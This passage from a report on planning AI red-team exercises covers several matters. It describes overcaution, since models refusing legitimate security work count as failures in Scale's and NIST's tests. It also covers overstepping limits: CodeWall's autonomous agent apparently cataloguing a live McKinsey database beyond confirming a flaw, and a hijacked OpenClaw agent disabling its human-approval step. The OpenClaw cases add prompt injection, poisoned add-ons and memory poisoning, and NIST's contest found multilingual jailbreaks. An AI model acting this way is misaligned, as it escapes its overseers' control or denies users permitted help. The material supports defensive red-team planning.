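A hired red team can avoid much of this argument by stating what each number counts. For example, it could write, "The database held 46.5 million messages, and we opened ten to confirm access." This is less dramatic than CodeWall's sentence, but the owner would know what had happened.

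### A disclosure policy as permission

When The Stack asked about legal trouble, Price said CodeWall had followed McKinsey's disclosure policy and regarded it as "explicit authorization" for testing within its rules. CodeWall reported the flaw promptly and requested safe harbour, a promise that McKinsey would not take legal action. Price also said that McKinsey's team corrected the blog post and agreed the publication date.

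That cooperation suggests that McKinsey did not regard CodeWall as an enemy, but it does not show that CodeWall had permission when the agent entered the database on 28 February. The request for safe harbour also casts some doubt on the claim that the policy had already given explicit authorisation.

Whether the hack was permitted depends largely on which systems the policy covered. McKinsey runs its programme through HackerOne, a company that connects organisations with outside security researchers. Under HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards*, each organisation publishes its own scope and conditions. DHInsights' *Autonomous agent hacks McKinsey’s AI platform in two hours* (2026) treats the hack as part of McKinsey's programme, which it says allows tests of "designated" systems. But Kiledjian notes that neither CodeWall nor independent reporting had confirmed that Lilli's live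 system was one of them. Even if it was, permission to look for flaws may not cover cataloguing the contents of a live database.

Other companies' published terms show how much the wording matters. BlueVoyant's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* expressly authorises good-faith research that follows its rules, excludes systems outside its scope, and asks researchers who are unsure to get in touch before testing. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Templates for Reporters* offers organisations standard wording on the scope of authorised testing and requires researchers to obey all applicable laws.

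In its *Responsible Disclosure Program Terms of Use*, BCG promises not to sue or complain to the police if a researcher complies with every condition. Researchers must stop testing a vulnerability as soon as they identify it. They may not access any third party's data, and they must declare that they have not accessed the personal data of BCG's customers or users.

CodeWall says it tested BCG under the firm's disclosure guidelines and accessed only what it needed to confirm each flaw and determine its impact. Yet its post describes the contents of a data warehouse with 3.17 trillion rows, including datasets that BCG had licensed from other companies. That is hard to reconcile with the instruction in BCG's current terms to stop once the flaw is identified, if the same terms applied in March. BCG reviewed drafts of the post and declined to comment for it.

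US law leaves some of this open. In 2021 the Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, in the case of a police officer who had used a valid login for an improper purpose. The law firm Nixon Peabody (2022) explains that the court took a "gates up/gates down" approach. The officer was allowed into the database, so the bad motive did not make the access unauthorised. By the same reasoning, a good motive would not help an outsider who had no right to enter. It is less clear whether an endpoint without a login counts as an open gate, especially when the visitor has to exploit a flaw to get further.

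In May 2022, the US Justice Department revised its policy and told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Act. But WSGR's *DOJ Acknowledges Limits to the CFAA* (2022) warns that researchers may still face civil claims. A National Law Review article lists the boundaries of permissible offensive work among the questions the new policy left unanswered. CodeWall is based in London, so British law may matter too.

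Two public registers have described the access as unauthorised: the AI Incident Database, which adds "reportedly", and OECD's *AI Agent Breaches McKinsey's Internal AI Platform, Exposing Sensitive Data*. Neither description is a legal finding, and an AI system generated the OECD's summary.

The agent's independence makes the question of permission harder. Kiledjian objects to CodeWall presenting its agent's choice of target as a selling point, because it is unclear who controls such a system and who is liable for what it does. CodeWall's accounts also leave some doubt about when the agent stopped. The company told the Financial Times that the agent automatically stopped trying to access files and reported the problems once it had found them. But CodeWall's blog post describes the agent moving on from the database flaw to search more widely, with 27 findings by the end of the day.

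A hired red team would settle these points in its rules of engagement before the agent ran. A company that relies on a public disclosure policy can settle some of them by stating in the policy which AI products are in scope, whether researchers may use autonomous agents, and how much data an agent may open before it has to stop.

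## MITRE ATLAS: a catalogue of public sources and attacker behaviour

CodeWall's agent got into McKinsey's database with the help of public documentation. MITRE ATLAS, an open catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has entries for searching public sources and for the steps attackers take afterwards. Planners can use it to check whether anyone has already carried out an attack they have in mind, and to find attacks they had not considered.

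ATLAS stands for Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) called the matrix that became ATLAS a first attempt and invited contributions. It also reported that attackers combined ordinary methods, such as phishing, with methods aimed at machine learning.

### How the catalogue is organised

ATLAS has four kinds of entry: tactics, techniques, case studies and mitigations. Some techniques have sub-techniques. A case study describes a recorded attack or demonstration step by step, and a mitigation is a defence against particular techniques.

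The data file for version 2026.07 of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) lists 16 tactics. The groups below are only a reading aid, and an attacker may skip stages or return to them.

| What the attacker is doing | Tactics |
|---|---|
| Preparing | Reconnaissance, Resource Development |
| Getting access | AI Model Access, Initial Access |
| Setting up and running the attack | AI Attack Staging, Execution |
| Keeping and extending control | Persistence, Privilege Escalation, Defense Evasion, Command and Control |
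| Exploring and gathering | Discovery, Credential Access, Lateral Movement, Collection |
| Causing harm | Exfiltration (taking data out), Impact |

Fourteen of these correspond to tactics in ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of how intruders behave in ordinary computer networks. The two without a counterpart are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging. Model access ranges from full knowledge of a model's internals to access to the physical place where the model's data comes from. By that definition, the intruders wearing patterned patches in the Carnegie Mellon wargame had access to the vision model without touching a computer.

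In August 2026 the training body EC-Council counted 170 techniques, 57 case studies and 35 mitigations in ATLAS (*What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, 2026). The 170 probably includes sub-techniques, since MITRE's May data file (2026) had 101 techniques. The catalogue has grown quickly since September 2025, when it had 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025).

ATT&CK also profiles attackers, and its October 2026 release includes 182 groups, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). None of the four kinds of entry in ATLAS profiles attackers, so planners have to learn about an attacker's motives and resources elsewhere.

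### From a harm to documented paths

ATLAS does not show which harms matter most to a particular company, so the owner has to choose those first, perhaps with Microsoft's method or Carnegie Mellon's. A planner can then take a chosen harm, such as the email assistant giving the customer list to an outsider, and read the matrix from the end backwards, looking for techniques that could cause it and for others that would make those techniques possible.

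| Tactic | Technique in ATLAS | What it would mean for the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Exfiltration | Exfiltration via AI agent tool invocation | The assistant sends the list to an outside address |
| Collection | Data from AI services | The assistant looks up the customer records |
| Execution | Indirect prompt injection | The assistant follows instructions in a stranger's email |
| Reconnaissance | Search victim-owned websites | The stranger learns from help pages what the assistant can read and send |

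Each row gives the team something to test and the owner a place to intervene. The chain is still a hypothesis. People have documented every link on other products, but the red team has to find out whether the links work in sequence on this one.

Many entries will not apply to a given system. MITRE labels techniques by the kind of system they affect, such as predictive, generative or agentic AI, so a company testing a fraud-detection model can skip most of the entries about agents.

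Other entries are missing because they belong in ATT&CK. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) recommends chaining ATLAS techniques for the AI part of a scenario and using ATT&CK for the surrounding steps, such as abusing a stolen password. This approach would have suited Lilli, where the entry point was an ordinary database flaw and the assets at risk included the system prompts.

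Besides a list of techniques, a threat model needs a diagram of the product. OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* pairs ATLAS with data flow diagrams of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. Its scope table includes the agent, the gateway that checks and routes messages, the connections to services such as WhatsApp and Slack, and the marketplace for add-ons. The diagrams show where data crosses a boundary, much as Trail of Bits' map of Comet did, and ATLAS lists what an attacker might do there.

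MITRE's *SAFE-AI Full Report* links ATLAS threats to NIST's standards so that organisations can select and assess security controls. If the owner has selected controls this way, the red team can check whether they work against the techniques they were chosen to counter.

### What an outsider can learn

The reconnaissance entries describe what attackers look for in public. The right-hand column below adds what a defender should assume as a result.

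| Public source | What it may contain | What to assume the attacker knows |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers | Methods in enough detail for others to reproduce them | The general design of the model, and how to build a similar one |
| Technical blogs | The software behind a product, how programs connect to it, and its uses | Which components to study for known flaws |
| Company websites | Product details, staff names and roles, business relationships | What the product does, who runs it and which partners it depends on |
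| Published vulnerability analyses | Attacks on common types of model, sometimes with working code | Every published attack on that type of model |
| Other open websites | Social media posts, news and search results about the company | Which platforms and suppliers the company uses |

MITRE distinguishes between journal articles and preprints, which researchers post before peer review. A company's preprints give a fairly current view of its researchers' work, whereas a journal article may describe work the company has since abandoned. Companies often train an openly available model further on their own data. An attacker who learns which model a company used can build a stand-in and practise on it. This practice won't appear in the company's logs because it happens on the attacker's computer.

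Blogs may be more useful to an attacker than papers because they cover practical details. A paper might explain how a company improved its search model, while an engineer's blog post might mention which product uses the model and how other programs send it requests.

MITRE's *Search Victim-Owned Websites* explains that staff names and product details on a company's website can help attackers find other sources for reconnaissance. For example, a name on a team page could lead to that person's papers and talks. The company may have approved each publication separately without anyone considering what the publications reveal together.

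Attackers can exploit weaknesses that others have already described. The ATLAS entry on vulnerability analyses covers both academic papers and existing implementations of the attacks in them. Defenders should therefore expect published attacks to be available to people who could not have invented them.

MITRE's *Search Open Websites/Domains* covers material a company may not control, such as news stories and social media. Precise search queries can reveal which software or services the company uses. Removing a page from the company's own website does little to hide facts that a supplier has also published in a press release.

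These assumptions can serve as the starting brief for testers who play outsiders. The testers would begin with everything in the right-hand column and nothing that only staff would know. If they have only a few days, the owner could give them the public material so they don't spend time finding it.

### Feasible, demonstrated and realized

Since September 2025, MITRE has graded techniques by the evidence that they work.

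- **Feasible:** researchers have shown that the technique works in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** a red team or a demonstration has shown that it works on a realistic system that uses AI.
- **Realized:** a threat actor has used it in a real incident.

Two case studies show the difference between the last two grades. The first, ShadowRay, concerns Ray, an open-source framework for running large AI workloads, and MITRE dates it to September 2023. PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes ATLAS entries, labels ShadowRay an incident and lists it under a realized technique for collecting models and other AI artifacts.

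The other case began with reconnaissance in which the researcher Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of control interfaces for OpenClaw, then called ClawdBot, on the public internet. He showed that an outsider could access the credentials behind them. PromptRiskDB's *Exposed ClawdBot Control Interfaces Leads to Credential Access and Execution* labels this case an exercise. The interfaces and their owners were real, but O'Reilly was not a criminal. EC-Council's phrase "57 real-world case studies" blurs this distinction, although the same article explains that they include red-team demonstrations.

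MITRE grades the reconnaissance entries for journals and technical blogs as feasible, and those for preprints and vulnerability analyses as demonstrated. It grades acquiring public AI artifacts, which comes under Resource Development, as realized. Real attackers may still read journals, since reading leaves little trace and investigators will seldom be able to show that a particular article helped an intruder.

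The grades are most useful for choosing between paths to the same harm. If an attacker could steal the customer list by a realized technique or a feasible one, the team should usually start with the realized one. The grades should not decide which harms to test for, because a feasible attack that could kill someone deserves more attention than a realized one that defaces a web page. They also don't measure frequency, since a single incident is enough for the top grade. A feasible technique may become practical when somebody releases a tool for it.

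### The OpenClaw investigation

OpenClaw is an agent that runs on a person's own computer and answers through the messaging services they already use. It can complete tasks without anyone watching. On 9 February 2026, MITRE (2026) published an investigation of four security cases involving OpenClaw, all from the previous 16 days.

| Date of case | What researchers found or demonstrated | What an attacker could gain |
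|---|---|---|
| 25 January | Control interfaces open to the public internet | Credentials for connected services and control of the agent |
| 26 January | A harmful "skill", or add-on, in a public registry | The ability to run code on the user's computer |
| 1 February | A malicious link that changed the agent's settings | Control of the whole computer |
| 3 February | A web page that planted lasting instructions in the agent | A way to keep sending it commands |

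In the second case, weaknesses in the registry also made the skill falsely appear trustworthy, with more than 4,000 downloads in an hour. A plan that treated popular add-ons as safe would have left this one out of scope.

MITRE's team broke each case into steps, matched the steps to ATLAS techniques and drew all four cases on one attack graph. The graph showed which techniques several cases shared, namely direct and indirect prompt injection, use of the agent's tools, and changes to its configuration. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, calls these "chokepoint" techniques that adversaries rely on.

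This is a good reason for planners to test those techniques early. The four cases start in different places, so a team that examined each one separately might recommend four unrelated fixes. Preventing the agent from changing its own security settings would remove an important step from at least one of the attacks, regardless of which link or message started it.

"Chokepoint" may be too strong a word, though. A technique that appears in several cases is not necessarily one that every attacker needs, and there are only four cases. Researchers found or demonstrated all four, so the shared techniques may partly reflect security researchers' interests during that fortnight. MITRE uses an attack's maturity as a proxy for its real-world likelihood, which is a lot to infer from this evidence.

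The report's central finding is that the most dangerous attacks may abuse an agent's trust, settings and independence instead of relying only on low-level software bugs. For instance, an attacker does not have to break into the computer if a poisoned skill can get an agent with broad permissions to do the work. MITRE also found that OpenClaw stored web pages, the user's commands and the output of add-ons in the same memory, without recording how far to trust each one. A test limited to one conversation could miss an instruction that takes effect days later.

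MITRE reported seven new techniques "unique to OpenClaw", but its table does not mark which ones they are. The table includes memory poisoning and changes to an agent's configuration, which had both been in ATLAS since September 2025. MITRE graded supply-chain compromise and sending data out through the agent's tools as realized, and the others as demonstrated. Those grades are based on evidence from elsewhere as well as from OpenClaw, so they do not show that criminals had attacked OpenClaw in these ways.

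The table pairs most techniques with defences, but lists the defence against configuration changes as still under investigation. To guard against data theft and destruction, MITRE recommends that a person approve the agent's actions. But in the 1 February case, an attacker who controlled the agent's settings could turn off the request for approval. A red team should therefore test both whether the approval step works and whether the agent can disable it.

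### The expansion of May 2026

The OpenClaw investigation was the first of MITRE's rapid response reports, in which MITRE aims to analyse new incidents sooner than it could in the ordinary catalogue. In May, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) described it in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* as part of a wider expansion. MITRE and its partners had added or updated more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 mitigations and more than 20 case studies, focusing particularly on agents and language models.

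MITRE also added a filter for the evidence grades, which lets a planner view attacks seen in use separately from those that exist only in research. It began releasing updates every month, so a plan should name the version of ATLAS it is based on. Secondary sources go out of date quickly. For example, *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) still listed 14 tactics in March, when ATLAS had 16.

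The project has started turning entries into repeatable tests. Its first scenarios simulate prompt injection against a company chatbot and let the user choose the model. Cunningham and Dotter said a public release of the code was planned. Such tests could save a small team a lot of work, but like other ready-made tools, they would reflect their makers' threat model.

### Publishing or holding back

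The first mitigation in ATLAS is to limit the public release of technical information about the AI in a company's products. In PromptRiskDB's copy, this includes researchers' names, departments and physical locations, which an attacker might use to work out the company's methods. A separate mitigation covers the release of models and related artifacts.

The argument for secrecy is that information lets an attacker choose a target and tailor the attack. A list of a product's components saves an intruder the work of identifying them, and a copy of its model allows unlimited practice. Lilli's public documentation, for example, shortened an attacker's search. Withholding such information also has little downside if nobody outside the company needs it.

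But people outside often need it. A hospital choosing a system to summarise patient records has to know what the developer tested and where the model performs badly. Researchers cannot check a result if the paper leaves out the method, and companies that hide their researchers' names will find it harder to recruit. Outside scrutiny also improves security. OpenClaw's maintainers publish their threat model and ask readers to report new threats, suggest attack chains and propose defences.

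ATLAS depends on people publishing attacks, including attacks on their own systems. MITRE's OpenClaw report ends with a request for new case studies and incident reports. The catalogue also helps attackers, who can read it too. MITRE has evidently decided that it helps defenders more, but has not published a measurement of either effect.

The evidence grades help a little in deciding what to withhold. MITRE has recorded real attackers acquiring public AI artifacts, while its entries for journals and technical blogs remain at the lowest grade. That supports more caution about releasing a production model than about publishing a paper. This evidence is weak because the use of a paper is so hard to detect, and the grades don't show how many attacks secrecy would have prevented. An attacker may also get the same information by guessing, as the hostile agent did when it tried thousands of addresses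 at Perplexity.

According to EC-Council, ATLAS also advises companies to prevent attackers from linking published approaches to the data, models and algorithms in production. This suits most companies better than publishing nothing. A company could publish its method, its test results and the model's known weaknesses while withholding server addresses and the exact configuration of the live product. MITRE points out that a company that hosts the models or data it releases may have some record of who downloaded them.

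Whatever the company decides, the red team should not rely on secrecy. If an assistant is safe only while nobody knows its system prompt, the red team should tell the owner, even if the prompt is still secret on the day of the test.

### Attacks that nobody recorded

A case reaches ATLAS only if somebody notices an attack and describes it publicly or to MITRE, and MITRE accepts it. Victims may miss a subtle attack or keep quiet about an embarrassing one, while researchers have strong reasons to publish. The catalogue therefore likely contains too many clever demonstrations and too few routine thefts, which makes it unreliable for estimating how common an attack is.

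*Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) compared ATLAS with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and identified 12 real-world attacks that ATLAS had not documented. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) found that ATLAS had thin coverage of harmful content, of attacks that combine text with images or sound, and of systems in which several agents work together. It also criticised ATLAS for relying on documented attacks instead of looking ahead. MITRE has since added many entries on agents, so the criticism of its agent coverage may be out of date. The objection to relying on past attacks still stands, and it applies to any catalogue of evidence.

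*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), which tracks attacks where the attackers used AI, has a similar problem. By 17 November 2026, it had collected 289 reports, 177 of them from that year. Only 57 had two or more independent publishers. It warns that its totals show what people noticed and wrote up, "which is not the same as what happened", and this warning also applies to ATLAS. The attacks it tracks are mostly not on AI systems, so its figures cannot fill the gaps in ATLAS.

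ATLAS also omits harms that involve no attacker. Because it describes adversaries, it doesn't naturally cover the distressed chatbot user in Microsoft's case study or a calendar agent that reveals a medical appointment by mistake. A plan based only on ATLAS would miss such cases.

Testing every relevant technique would not prove a product safe either. The research centre where Sundar is a director has found that high coverage of ATT&CK techniques can hide gaps in how defenders have implemented their protections. Similarly, one failed prompt injection does not justify a tick beside "prompt injection" for the whole product.

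An attack's absence from ATLAS is poor evidence that it is unlikely. Lateral movement, in which an intruder moves from one compromised system to others, has long been a standard part of ordinary hacking, but MITRE added it to ATLAS as a tactic only in October 2025. Before then, a planner who assumed that unlisted attacks were unlikely might have tested an AI agent thoroughly without checking what else an intruder could reach from it.

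## Two misuse tests: agreeing what counts as harm

ATLAS describes attacks on AI systems, but in a misuse case the victim is somebody else. A user with an ordinary account asks a model for help in harming that victim, and the model provides it. Nobody breaks into anything, and the product may be working as its developer intended. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, notes that some developers' safety frameworks separate deliberate misuse of this kind from unintentional risk.

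Testing for misuse changes most of the plan. The asset belongs to someone who may never have heard of the product. The threat actor doesn't need a stolen password, and the attack surface is mainly the conversation and any tools the model can use. Success is also harder to recognise. A team knows it has succeeded when it extracts a planted customer record, but if it gets a model to explain a hacking method, somebody has to decide whether such an explanation is harmful. That decision should come before testing. Microsoft's scam test raised the same difficulty because it had a working system but no victim.

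### Scale AI's two scores

Scale AI sells red teaming to AI developers, other companies and public bodies. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) explains how the company tests whether a model would help someone carry out a cyberattack.

The topic of a request is a poor guide to harm because attackers and defenders need the same knowledge. A security team may run a port scanner to find and close open ports on a network, while a criminal runs the same program to find a way in. An explanation of ransomware and working ransomware share a topic, but only the working ransomware can lock a hospital's files.

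Scale writes two documents before testing starts. One is a taxonomy that sorts attackers' capabilities into eight kinds, such as reconnaissance and data theft, and lists 20 ways a tester can try to talk a model into helping. The other is a framework that tells reviewers how to score each conversation.

Reviewers first score what the user asked for, using the prompt alone. They read the reply only afterwards, because the same prompt looks innocent next to a harmless answer and malicious next to a dangerous one. They then score how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm, by asking what the user would still have to do. Someone with an explanation still has to write the code and find a target, while someone with working code only has to find a target.

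The two scores together determine how serious a finding is.

| What the user asked for | What the model gave | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Help with a defensive question | Working attack code | Can count as a failure |
| Help checking the user's own code | A working scanner | Medium finding |
| Help against a named target | The same working scanner | Critical finding |
| Help against a named victim | A description of a method | Failure |

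Reviewers score a conversation as a whole because an attacker may split a job into pieces that each look harmless. They also ignore cover stories, so a request from someone who claims to be a penetration tester gets the same score as it would without the claim.

The scanner example shows a limit of this approach. An attacker who knows the rules will leave out the target's name and ask for help with "my own code". The finding then drops from critical to medium, although the scanner is just as dangerous. The request score measures the intent the user reveals, so it is more useful for judging the model's behaviour than for estimating harm to a victim.

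### Refusal as a failure

Scale also fails a model that refuses a legitimate request. Most people who ask for security help are developers, students and defenders, and a refusal leaves them worse off without stopping an attacker who can use a more permissive model. To check for this, Scale's testers write four versions of a request on the same topic and see whether the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises.

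Scale Labs, the company's research group, studied the same problem using 2,390 real interactions from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where students defend computer networks. The students had permission to do the work, so the researchers could measure how often models refused legitimate defenders without guessing at anyone's motives.

Models can also respond to how a request is introduced rather than to what it asks for. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which three leading models refused one request but complied with another that differed only in its introductory wording. The paper proposes judging requests by their content, by weighing their contribution to an attack and the damage that could follow against their value to defenders and how often legitimate users need them. A fifth property,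 technical complexity, affects both sides.

Some developers accept a certain amount of wrongful refusal. Anthropic said it expected its Fable 5 model to block activities such as penetration testing and exploit development until the company had better ways to restrict access to known good users. It acknowledged that security professionals do this work every day. Under Scale's rules, refusing an authorised tester would count as a failure, even though Anthropic intended it. Planners therefore need to know the model owner's policy before they score anything, but they can still report which legitimate work it blocks.

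A working scanner for a user's own code already counts as a medium finding in Scale's framework, and an outright refusal would fail too. The acceptable answer is somewhere between the two, and testers need examples of it as well as of failures.

### What Scale's percentages measure

In September 2026 Scale ran 1,849 single-message prompts, all written by people, against six models. A language model judged the replies, marking a violation when a reply was both useful for attack rather than defence and specific enough to act on.

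| Model | Share of prompts producing a violation | Number of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Leading open-weight model | 44% | About 814 |
| Every closed frontier model | Under 16% | Fewer than 296 |
| The two best closed models | Under 1% | 18 or fewer |

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it, while a closed model is available only through its developer's service. The gap is large enough to be informative even if the judge made a fair number of mistakes. At the bottom of the table, though, a few misjudged replies could change which of the two best models came first.

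The percentages count only violations. A model that refused every message would score a perfect 0%, although Scale's own framework would fail it for refusing legitimate requests. Buyers therefore need the refusal rate for harmless requests as well as the violation rate. The testing company Artificial Analysis launched an index in December 2026 that combines the two. According to its *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

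The test also falls short of Scale's own advice. Oathout and colleagues recommend testing a model as a coding agent that writes and runs programs, with cyber experts judging what it builds. Single-message tests graded by a language model show whether a model will answer, but not whether its code would work or whether it would build a tool over several turns. This published part of Scale's work is close to a benchmark, but people with offensive-security skills can use the same taxonomy to explore further.

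Scale has a commercial interest in concluding that developers need careful cyber red teaming, and the developers it might test are also potential customers. It also has ties to government. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes a chemistry benchmark that Scale produced under a research agreement with a NIST centre, with government experts advising on its scope and question taxonomy. These ties don't make the percentages wrong, but the percentages would be more convincing if an outside team ran the same prompts and got similar results.

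### A red team open to the public

In 2024 the non-profit Humane Intelligence and NIST invited the public to test AI systems. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* that a developer's own team tends to favour the developer's categories of harm and may not be diverse enough to find others. They wanted ordinary users to help decide what counts as harm in a particular setting.

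NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme included a contest in which participants attacked three language models. The online round, in September and October, was open to any US resident aged 18 or over, and 457 people enrolled. The scenarios were deliberately harmless, and *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) explains which risk each one stood in for.

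| Scenario | What testers tried to produce | The risk it represented |
|---|---|---|
| TV spoilers | Plot details from after a set episode | Easier access to dangerous information, such as biological material |
| Meal planner | Food that broke the user's dietary requirements | Worse service for some groups of people |
| Travel guide | Invented places or impossible routes | False information stated with confidence |

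NIST set "redlines" for each scenario that separated safe from unsafe behaviour. Its *ARIA Red Teamer Orientation* told participants to study them before they began. Trained assessors judged the results, including refusals. NIST's report on the pilot (2025) says that an application violates a guardrail if it releases prohibited content or withholds permitted content. A television guide therefore fails if it refuses to discuss a series at all, just as a model would fail Scale's test if it refused to explain a port scanner.

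These substitutes let hundreds of strangers practise extracting forbidden information without anyone handling instructions for a weapon. But developers train models specifically to refuse requests about weapons and probably give much less attention to the endings of television series, so whether a model gives away a plot may not predict whether it would give away dangerous information.

Written redlines did not remove disagreement or doubt. NIST's annotators recorded 964 risk assessments during the pilot. They found a guardrail violation in 185, found none in 445 and could not determine whether there was one in 111. In the other 223, they skipped that question because of an earlier answer. In the assessments that NIST calls calibrated, annotators found 49 violations and 218 non-violations. Violations made up 18% of the clear answers in the calibrated assessments, compared with 29% in the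 964.

These figures cover 508 conversations from scripted tests, red teaming and ordinary use, so none of them is a success rate for the public red team. The wider pilot involved seven applications from five organisations, according to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues. About one in seven judgements on television spoilers, recipes or travel plans ended in "unable to determine", so planners should expect at least as much doubt about computer code.

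### Six NIST categories and 139 findings

The organisers selected the in-person team from the 30 highest scorers in the online round. The team met from 24 to 26 October 2024 at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and information security in Arlington, Virginia. Four owners had volunteered their systems. Axios' *Government-backed program recruiting a team to stress-test AI* (2024) reported that only products for workplace tasks, such as coding and process automation, were eligible.

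The red teamers worked in two teams. They tried to make the systems produce harmful results in six risk categories, and they assessed whether those categories were useful for red teaming. The categories came from a NIST document published that July, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), which lists 12 risks, including information about chemical and biological weapons, harmful bias, data privacy, intellectual property and environmental impact.

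Choosing six of the 12 set the scope, since a finding outside those six had no obvious place in the results. Not all six concerned misuse. For example, the organisers wanted to know whether a product could foster an unhealthy emotional bond, which harms the user rather than a third party.

Kennedy and colleagues describe the design but give no numerical results. The numbers come from press accounts of an unpublished government report. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* says that about 40 people found 139 new ways to bypass the systems' safeguards in two days. The teams attacked Meta's language model Llama, Synthesia's video avatar generator, the AI modelling platform Anote, and a security product from Robust Intelligence, which Cisco now owns.

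Llama, for instance, gave information about joining terrorist groups when testers asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. Other systems revealed personal data or gave guidance on cyberattacks. The participants also reportedly found some of NIST's categories too vague to use. That is plausible, because NIST's "information integrity" category includes content that may not acknowledge uncertainty, and a strict reader could apply that to many chatbot answers.

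The accounts differ on small points. *Red Teaming 2*, a participant's post on a Williams College site, mentions more than 500 people in the online round, compared with the paper's 457. The 40 attendees may include people other than the 30 invited scorers. More importantly, the figure of 139 can't be compared with Scale's 44%, because nobody has published how many attempts the teams made or how severe the findings were.

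According to The Decoder, people familiar with the report told WIRED that officials withheld it to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment. Whatever the reason, other owners of similar products lost the chance to check for the same failures. The plan for any exercise that relies on public volunteers should include an agreement on who may publish the results and when.

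A borrowed list of harms can also change. In July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the parent framework, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). The revision is still in progress, so a plan should record which version it uses, as with ATLAS. NIST has continued the wider programme and published a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations in September 2026.

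### Who defined harm and what they could miss

| | Scale's test | Online public round | In-person public round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who defined harm | Scale | NIST, through redlines for each scenario | NIST, through six broad categories |
| Who tested | Authors of prompts written in advance | 457 enrolled members of the public | High scorers from the online round |
| What the design could miss | Attacks that develop over several messages | How models treat truly dangerous requests | How often an attack would succeed |

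Scale's narrow definition makes its six models easy to compare, but it limits the test to harms that fit its eight capabilities. The in-person exercise gave people more freedom and covered more languages, which probably helped them find Llama's failures, but its vague categories made the findings harder to count. A planner with enough time could let a varied group explore first, then write precise rules for the most worrying failures and measure how common those failures are.

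In its pilot, NIST used a questionnaire to ask red teamers whether they had produced harmful results outside the scenario. This is an easy way to catch unexpected harms, and even a tightly scoped misuse test can include the question.

Both the public exercise and Scale's test assessed a system's output. Neither compared users with people who had no access to the system, so they can't show how much harm the system would add.

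### Harm beyond a web search

A model may give a dangerous answer that anyone could have found in a minute. NIST observes that harm presumes a baseline, a situation that the AI makes worse. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines "harmful capability uplift" as the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. It calls for evaluators to measure this uplift with human participants.

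Suppose 100 beginners try to complete a harmless exercise on a practice network. Half are allowed to search the web, and the other half can also use a model. If 10 people in the first group finish and 25 in the second, the model has raised the success rate from 20% to 50%. If 45 finish in each group, the model has added little on that exercise, even if it answered every question. The result applies to beginners, and experts might gain more or less.

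Scale also uses the term "capability uplift", but with a different meaning. Its reviewers ask what the user still lacks after reading the model's reply. A model that outputs a complete program would score high even if the same program were free to download. Scale's measure is quicker and needs no volunteers, but it can overstate how much the model changes the danger.

A better experiment starts with a particular attacker. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, tells evaluators to identify the tools the attacker already has and the bottleneck the model removes. They can then measure changes in the attack's speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise. The Frontier Model Forum similarly advises companies to write scenarios that name the attacker and the stages of an attack, and to mark the stages where AI help would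 matter most.

Web search is becoming a less adequate baseline. In 2024 NIST cited research in which the language models of the time gave minimal help with planning a biological attack beyond what ordinary searches provided. In cybersecurity, Oathout and colleagues cite tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which models completed 9% of apprentice-level tasks in late 2023 and 50% two years later. They also cite Anthropic's disclosure in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool against roughly thirty organisations, with AI doing an estimated 80 to 90% of the work. Because a search engine can supply instructions but can't carry them out, a test that only compares how much people learn wouldn't measure the labour that an agent saves them.

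Developers can also use the choice of baseline as an excuse. Scale argues that refusing a legitimate user achieves little when attackers can turn to open-weight models. That is reasonable when the request is for an explanation of port scanning. But if every developer used its most permissive rival as the baseline, each could release a slightly more dangerous model and say it added almost nothing to what attackers could already do. Planners can avoid this by reporting results against both a web search and the best freely available model.

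### How OpenAI chooses domains, experts and access

Developers have to settle these questions before they invite outsiders in. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI did it. Its staff first choose the areas to test, based on early evaluations, expected new abilities, past policy problems and likely uses. For each area they ask, "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" The outside experts can then refine or widen the list.

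For science and cybersecurity, OpenAI asks whether the model meaningfully changes the speed, accuracy, efficiency, cost or expertise involved, which is close to asking whether the model adds harm. For violence and self-harm, it asks whether the model refuses. This makes sense because encouragement to self-harm can hurt someone even if similar text is easy to find.

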